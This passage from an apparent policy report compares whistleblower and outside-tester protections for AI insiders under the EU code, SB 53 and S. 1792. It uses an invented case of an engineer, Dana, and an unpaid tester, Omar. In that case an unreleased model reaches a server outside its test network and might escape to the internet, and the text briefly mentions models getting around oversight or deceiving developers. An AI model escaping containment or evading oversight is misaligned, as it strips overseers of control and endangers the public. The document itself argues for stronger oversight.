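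European human rights law gives some protection to an engineer who discloses information when no rule has been broken. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Raphaël Halet, whom Luxembourg had fined €1,000 for giving a journalist tax documents from his employer, the accounting firm PwC. The tax arrangements were not shown to be illegal, but the court decided that the public interest in them outweighed the harm to PwC. Courts weigh each case separately, however, so the engineer can't know in advance whether she would win.

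The rules on public disclosure are more useful for deciding whether an insider may go public than how much she may publish. The Whistleblowing Directive requires reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, a test that publishing instructions for making a pathogen would rarely meet. But a public warning without evidence is easy to dismiss, as the "Right to Warn" signatories found.

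Cybersecurity researchers have a partial solution. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. This protects users while pressing the maker to act. An AI whistleblower could similarly warn the public that a regulator had failed to act, but hold back the technical details until the company had fixed the problem. This approach doesn't work for dangers that can't be fixed. If a company has already published the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, explaining how to use it for that purpose will always be dangerous.

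Americans have far less protection for speaking publicly. Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook executive, argued in a lecture in November 2026 that AI insiders need protection from non-disclosure agreements, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). The British reforms she was discussing would free victims of crime and workplace harassment to speak to anyone, but would not cover an engineer worried about a model. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's federal bill protects reports to journalists. If a regulator ignores an American engineer, she can usually say in public that she is worried, unless she has signed a non-disparagement agreement. But her employer could sue her for publishing the test results behind her concern.

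## What would a disclosure and whistleblower clause need to contain?

A strong clause would protect anyone whose work gives them inside knowledge of a model, and cover reports of serious dangers as well as breaches of law. It would also make the company disclose enough for others to check that it keeps its promises. A code could do most of this without legislation, but only a statute can bind companies that refuse to sign, let a court order a company to reinstate someone, or protect people from prosecution.

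In an invented case, Dana works in California for a large AI developer that has signed the EU code and falls under SB 53. She measures how well its models write software and isn't on the safety team. Most of her savings are in company shares, which she can sell only when the company arranges a sale. During a routine test, she sees an unreleased model reach a server outside its test network and comes to believe it could get onto the internet. Her manager says the team will look into it after the release.

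The table sets out a clause that would protect her. It pairs each promise with a disclosure that would let the AI Office, or in some cases the public, check it.

| Element | What the company promises | What it discloses | Can a code deliver this alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | To protect anyone with inside access through work or a written agreement | Its full policy, and how many contractors and outside testers have access | Yes, at companies that sign |
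| Dangers | To accept reports of legal breaches, breaches of its safety framework, and substantial and specific dangers | Its safety framework, and yearly totals for each type of concern | Yes |
| Belief | To protect reasonable beliefs, whatever the person's motive | To the AI Office, its reasons for rejecting any report | Yes |
| Internal channel | To run a channel that answers to the board | Who runs it and which directors see the reports | Yes |
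| External channel | To let people go straight to a regulator, legislator or lawyer | What it tells staff about these routes | Partly. Only a statute can make a regulator investigate |
| Public warnings | To accept them if other routes fail or the danger is imminent | To the AI Office, the dates of earlier reports and of its answers | Partly. Criminal law still applies |
| Deadlines | To acknowledge reports in seven days, give monthly updates and decide urgent cases before a release | Its typical and longest reply times | Yes, for its own replies |
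| Anonymity | To accept anonymous reports and never try to identify the sender | To the AI Office, any search of staff devices or messages after a report | Yes |
| Confidentiality agreements | Never to enforce them against a protected report | To the AI Office, every standard contract | Yes, for its own secrets |
| Retaliation | Not to dismiss people, cancel their shares or cut off their access | To the AI Office, how many people who reported later left or lost shares or access | Yes, if the company puts it in contracts |
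| Remedies | To return shares, restore access and pay legal costs | To the AI Office, the outcome of each dispute | Partly. Court orders, fines and visas need a statute |
| Notice | To explain these rights and their limits every year | The notice, and the share of people who acknowledged it | Yes |
| Figures | To publish yearly statistics on reports and outcomes | The statistics, with an outside auditor's opinion | Yes |

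### Who the clause protects

Laws that list particular kinds of worker tend to leave people out. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that lawmakers cut board members, corporate officers and contractors from SB 53, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Gitau and colleagues give an older example from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Two senators complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company.

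A code could avoid this by protecting anyone whose job or written agreement gives them access to an unreleased model or non-public safety information. That would include Dana, whatever her team is called. The company would get more reports from people who had misunderstood what they saw, and it would need someone to sort the reports.

Protection should also depend on the company, not the model. METR (2026) notes that the AI Office can exempt a model above the EU's computing threshold or include one below it. If the clause covered only models with systemic risk, Dana could lose her protection because officials reclassified the model she was testing.

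Dana's employer pays her to find flaws, so it could argue that her warning was ordinary work and not whistleblowing. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, recommends explicitly protecting this "duty speech". But an evaluation engineer may write hundreds of bug reports a year, and after a dismissal she could present any of them as a protected disclosure. The clause could limit this by covering routine reports only if they describe a serious danger or a breach.

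Ganz and Koch would also protect people who help a whistleblower and anyone the company wrongly suspects of being one. If only four people saw Dana's test results, her employer could easily punish the wrong person.

### Which dangers it covers, and how sure Dana must be

SB 53's list of catastrophic risks leaves out some obvious dangers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a hypothetical model that gives terrorists excellent help with conventional explosives. The paper discusses a draft of SB 53, but the final law has the same gap because the only weapons it lists are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

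LawAI contrasts this with Illinois's general whistleblower law, which covers any activity that an employee believes in good faith "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". A code could borrow this wording to describe the dangers that employees can report. People would sometimes disagree about what counts as "substantial", so the drafters could add examples, such as a model that reaches systems outside its test network or a company that leaves a bad result out of a report. The clause should also cover breaches of the company's own safety framework, which are usually easier to show than a substantial danger.

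The Illinois good-faith test would protect an honest person with very poor evidence. A reasonable-belief test is fairer to companies because people would have to consider their evidence before making an alarming accusation. Ganz and Koch would compare the whistleblower with a reasonable person of similar expertise in the same position. Dana would pass this test even if the company had a second firewall that nobody had told her about.

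Ganz and Koch say employers often defeat valid claims by arguing that the whistleblower had mixed motives or that someone else had already disclosed the information. One sentence in the clause could rule out both arguments. A company could still read the definitions narrowly when it handles reports, so it should have to tell the AI Office why it rejected any report.

### Internal, external and public channels

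SB 53 requires large developers to have a "reasonable" internal reporting process but doesn't say who should run it. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the job could go to the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom the whistleblower accuses. Ganz and Koch would put the process under the board. This would fit the EU code, which already suggests that a board committee oversee systemic risk. But directors are part-time and may not understand Dana's test logs, so the committee would need technical staff who don't answer to the head of research.

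The clause should also let Dana go straight to a regulator, since her manager has already put her off. It should name the authorities she can approach, including foreign ones such as the AI Office. It should also list members of Congress explicitly, because the Institute for Law & AI thinks SB 53's phrase "federal authority" may not cover them.

Secrets could leak from each extra recipient. LawAI adds that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff. The clause could prevent most of this harm by protecting disclosures of secrets only when they are made in confidence to an authority or a lawyer.

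Staff will use an external channel only if they expect someone competent to read their reports. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite a survey in which every respondent from a leading developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't say how many people answered, and people who respond to a whistleblower group's survey may be unusually sceptical. A code can't give a government more expertise, but California's Attorney General has announced plans to hire an AI expert.

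Protection for public warnings is the most contentious part of the clause. In their guide, Ganz and Koch advise American lawmakers against it because it would be unprecedented in the United States, but in the same month they and two co-authors asked Congress to provide it. That caution may suit a state bill that has to survive strong opposition, but a lack of precedent matters less in a code because companies agree to it voluntarily. Google's answers to the Future of Life Institute suggest that it already accepts something similar.

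The clause could protect a public warning if the company and a regulator have failed to act, or if the danger is imminent. Dana could then say that her employer was about to release a model she believed could escape, but she couldn't publish the method it used. A mistaken warning could damage the company's reputation before it could respond.

### Deadlines and anonymity

The EU Directive gives a company three months to provide feedback, which could be too late for Dana if the release is ten days away. The clause needs a faster track for dangers that may soon become irreversible, with an answer within perhaps five working days and always before the release. Signatories should be able to manage this, since they have already agreed to report serious cyberattacks to the AI Office within five days. Some people would mark every report as urgent, so someone independent of the product team should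 decide which ones qualify.

Companies should publish their longest reply time as well as the typical one. An average could look good even if the company had ignored one serious warning for six months.

Anonymity is harder to guarantee. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify people who use its anonymous channel, and that they are easier to identify if only a few employees can use it. The clause should open the channel to everyone it protects and forbid attempts to identify those who use it. The company would still need to investigate real thefts of secrets, but it could require a director's approval before searching anyone's messages and tell the AI Office afterwards. Even then, a detailed report about Dana's test could only have come from a few people, so she can't rely on anonymity alone.

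### Confidentiality agreements

LawAI observes that some companies write extremely broad confidentiality agreements out of caution, without meaning to silence anyone. Such an agreement could deter Dana as much as one meant to silence her. The company should therefore put a plain exception for protected reports in every agreement and waive any conflicting terms people have already signed.

This would be only a small burden on an honest company, because it could still sue someone who sold its secrets or published a model's weights. The AI Office could check the promise by reading the company's standard contracts. If the company also published the wording of the exception, staff could compare it with what they had signed.

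### Shares, access and other retaliation

Even without dismissing Dana, her employer could hurt her badly by leaving her out of the next share sale. The clause should therefore define this as retaliation, as well as cancelling shares or stopping them from vesting. Gitau and colleagues suggest that a remedy that excludes equity might cover only 20–30% of what a whistleblower loses. They add that a $600,000 payout would hardly matter to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation.

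They also raise accelerated vesting, which would immediately give a whistleblower the shares she would otherwise earn later. This would strongly encourage reporting, but it could also tempt someone who expects to lose her job to file a weak report. It might be better for Dana's shares to keep vesting on their normal schedule until the dispute ends. If she won, she would keep them, and the company wouldn't have to argue about what they were worth.

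The clause should also cover access to models, because an engineer needs to run the newest ones to do her job well and an outside tester can't work without access. The AI Office should see how many people who made reports lost access, lost shares or left within a year. At a single company these numbers would be small enough to identify individuals, so the public should see only broad ranges.

### Where a code needs a statute

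A code can commit companies to putting some remedies in their contracts. Companies could promise to pay a whistleblower's legal costs if she wins, allow her at least three years to bring a claim, and never force her into arbitration. This would be clearer than SB 53, which Luskin criticises for lacking a proper time limit and set of remedies.

Other remedies need a statute. Only lawmakers can make courts presume that a dismissal soon after a report was retaliation, or let a judge temporarily return Dana to her job against the company's wishes. Fines also need a statute, as do the criminal penalties that Ganz and Koch want for individual managers who retaliate. A company could keep a foreign employee on its payroll during a dispute, but only the government can let her stay in the country afterwards.

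### Notice and statistics

The annual notice should explain the clause's limits as well as its promises. The company should also send it to contractors and outside testers, who are less likely to see a poster in the office. SB 53 already requires employees who receive a written annual notice to acknowledge it, so reporting the share who did would take a company little extra work.

The yearly statistics should show how many reports the company received, what they concerned, how long it took to answer and what it changed as a result. The clause shouldn't set a target for the number of reports, because a company could meet it by discouraging people from reporting or by relabelling trivial complaints as reports. Signatories to the EU code already commit to reviewing at least once a year whether they have followed their safety frameworks, and they could add these figures to that review.

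An outside auditor would make the figures more believable. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 describes annual audits of whether developers follow their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new profession of AI auditing time to grow. The final law dropped the audits. A code could still require them of its signatories, though small companies might need a cheaper version.

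### Safe harbours for outside testers

Employment law mostly doesn't cover outside testers, so they depend more on a code than employees do. The second draft of the EU code, published by the European Commission, had separate rules for tests before and after a model's release.

Under Measure 16.1, outside assessors would receive enough information, time and access to test a model before its release, and could report their results independently. The company would guarantee not to retaliate against them, including by restricting their access. If it disagreed with their conclusions, it would have to say so in its model report. Some companies feared that outside testing would in effect become a requirement for approval. The drafters answered that companies could ignore the assessors' recommendations and needed to submit the results only when they released the model.

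Measure 16.2 dealt with tests after release. Companies that kept their models closed would create a safe harbour for testers who follow agreed rules. The draft suggested six indicators:

- published rules for access and responsible disclosure
- rewards for people who find flaws
- access within 30 days of a formal request
- permission to publish findings 60 days after notifying the company
- inclusion of all independent test results in the model report
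- protection from legal or financial consequences

The drafters noted that few people had objected to the first draft's version of this measure.

The final code kept more of the commitments to independent evaluators than of the whistleblower commitment. According to Zacherl's copy, signatories "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators for testing a released model or publishing what they find. This is a firm commitment, unlike the whistleblower example in Measure 8.3. Evaluators also get free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can't train its models on evaluators' tests without permission.

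Evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant risk to public safety, or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. These conditions seem reasonable, and the normal limit is shorter than the 60 days in the second draft.

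But the final text has large gaps. The promise appears to cover only evaluators the company has accepted under its own published criteria. The company decides how many evaluators are "adequate" and has no deadline for answering applications. It also doesn't have to provide this access for a model it considers at least as safe as one already assessed. For tests before release, the code still calls for proper access and resources but drops the second draft's explicit guarantee against retaliation.

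The case for protecting unpaid researchers is strong. Ganz and Koch argue that outside evaluators are best placed to oversee models because they don't face the developers' conflicting incentives. A tester who earns nothing from the company is more independent still. Yet a non-disclosure agreement could forbid her to warn even a regulator. And if a safe harbour covers only the testers a company picks, the company can leave out its harshest critics.

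Companies can fairly reply that a criminal could claim to be a researcher, and that someone testing a model's safeguards looks much like someone trying to misuse it. A security team must be able to close a suspicious account quickly. The clause could allow this but require someone outside the team to review the decision within a few days if the user says she was doing research. The company would also report how many applications it received, how many it accepted, and how many researchers' accounts it closed. The company would have to pay for the reviews, which might occasionally restore access to the wrong person.

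A company can offer a generous safe harbour and promise not to sue a researcher for getting around its safeguards, but only a statute could stop a prosecutor from charging her under computer-crime laws.

### Dana's case under different rules

Suppose Dana reports the danger to both the California Attorney General and the AI Office. The company then fires her and bars her from the next share sale. The table shows who would protect her, and who would protect Omar, an unpaid outside tester who finds the same problem.

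| Rules | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| General law alone | Nobody, unless the danger also breaks a rule | Nobody |
| Measure 8.3 | The AI Office, weakly | The AI Office, weakly, if his testing counts as work for the company |
| SB 53 | A court, probably only if the company broke the Act or its own safety framework | Nobody |
| S. 1792, if Congress passes it | The Labor Department, then a federal court, if the bill covers reports to state or foreign authorities | Nobody, because the company doesn't pay him |
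| The full clause in a code | A court, through her contract | A court, through his access agreement |
| The full clause in a code and a statute | A court, with stronger remedies | A court, if the statute covers unpaid testers |

A poorly sealed test network may be legal, in which case California's general whistleblower law, in its Labor Code, would give Dana no claim. LawAI notes that courts sometimes protect whistleblowers on public policy grounds even when no statute applies, but that it is hard to predict when they will. Dana would be better off if she worked in Illinois, where the general law covers dangers.

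Measure 8.3 covers her report to the AI Office, because loss of control is one of the systemic risks in the code. It doesn't cover what she told her manager, and the California Attorney General is probably not one of its "competent authorities". If the company could show that it dismissed her for her other reports, she would have even less protection. The AI Office could treat the dismissal as a sign of a poor risk culture, but it couldn't give her back her job or shares.

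SB 53 is more helpful, but Dana may not count as an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, because she tests coding ability. Even if she did, she would need good grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A fall in the company's share price wouldn't count towards the $1 billion.

Her best argument under *California SB 53* (2025) is that the company broke its own framework. The law requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If her employer's framework promises to contain models during tests, and she reasonably believes the company has left a known gap in containment unfixed, she can report a violation. The general Labor Code would then protect her even though she isn't on the safety team. If the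 framework says only that the company "may consider" containment, she probably has no case.

The U.S. Senate bill S. 1792 would suit her better because it covers every employee. Her manager's decision to wait until after the release looks like a failure to respond appropriately to a danger. The bill separately covers security lapses that could let someone steal the model, and she might argue that a hole in the test network is one. She could win reinstatement and double back pay, and probably recover her vested shares. It is less clear that the bill would protect her reports to the authorities. "The Attorney General" in a federal bill means the US Attorney General, and the bill doesn't specify whether "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" includes a state or foreign one. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add state regulators and attorneys general explicitly.

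With the full clause, Dana wouldn't have to fit her warning into any of these categories. She could use the urgent channel, and the company would have to answer before the release. If it dismissed her anyway, she could sue for breach of contract, keep her shares while the case continued and recover her legal costs if she won. The AI Office could also compare the company's account with its record of reports and departures. But she would still have to prove that the company dismissed her because of her report. If a statute backed the clause, the company might have to prove that it had another reason, and a judge could order it to take her back in the meantime.

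### If the tester is unpaid

Omar works for a university and tests the same model before its release. The company gives him access under a written agreement but doesn't pay him. When he says he will tell the authorities what he has found, the company closes his account and threatens to enforce his non-disclosure agreement.

California's Labor Code doesn't protect Omar, because he isn't the company's employee. SB 53 gives him a way to report but no protection. Members of the public can tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and the report is exempt from public records requests. But the office doesn't have to review it, and a model that could escape may not count as an incident until it has hurt someone or deceived its developer.

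Measure 8.3 may cover Omar if he writes to the AI Office, since it protects people who learned of a risk through "work-related activities performed for the Signatory". But the company could argue that he was working for his university. The EU code's firmer promise to evaluators doesn't apply yet, because the model isn't on the market. If he had found the flaw a month after release, as one of the company's accepted evaluators, the company would have broken that promise by closing his account.

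S. 1792 doesn't cover him because the company doesn't pay him. Gitau and colleagues propose an amendment that would cover people with written access agreements, including him. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any company whose contract lets it influence a tester's work, whether or not the tester is paid.

The full clause would cover Omar through his access agreement. The company would have to restore his account and give up its claim under the non-disclosure agreement, at least for a confidential report to the authorities. Compensation is harder to work out, because he has lost no wages and a court might value his lost access at almost nothing. The access agreement could instead set a fixed payment in advance, large enough that the company would rather reopen his account than pay it.
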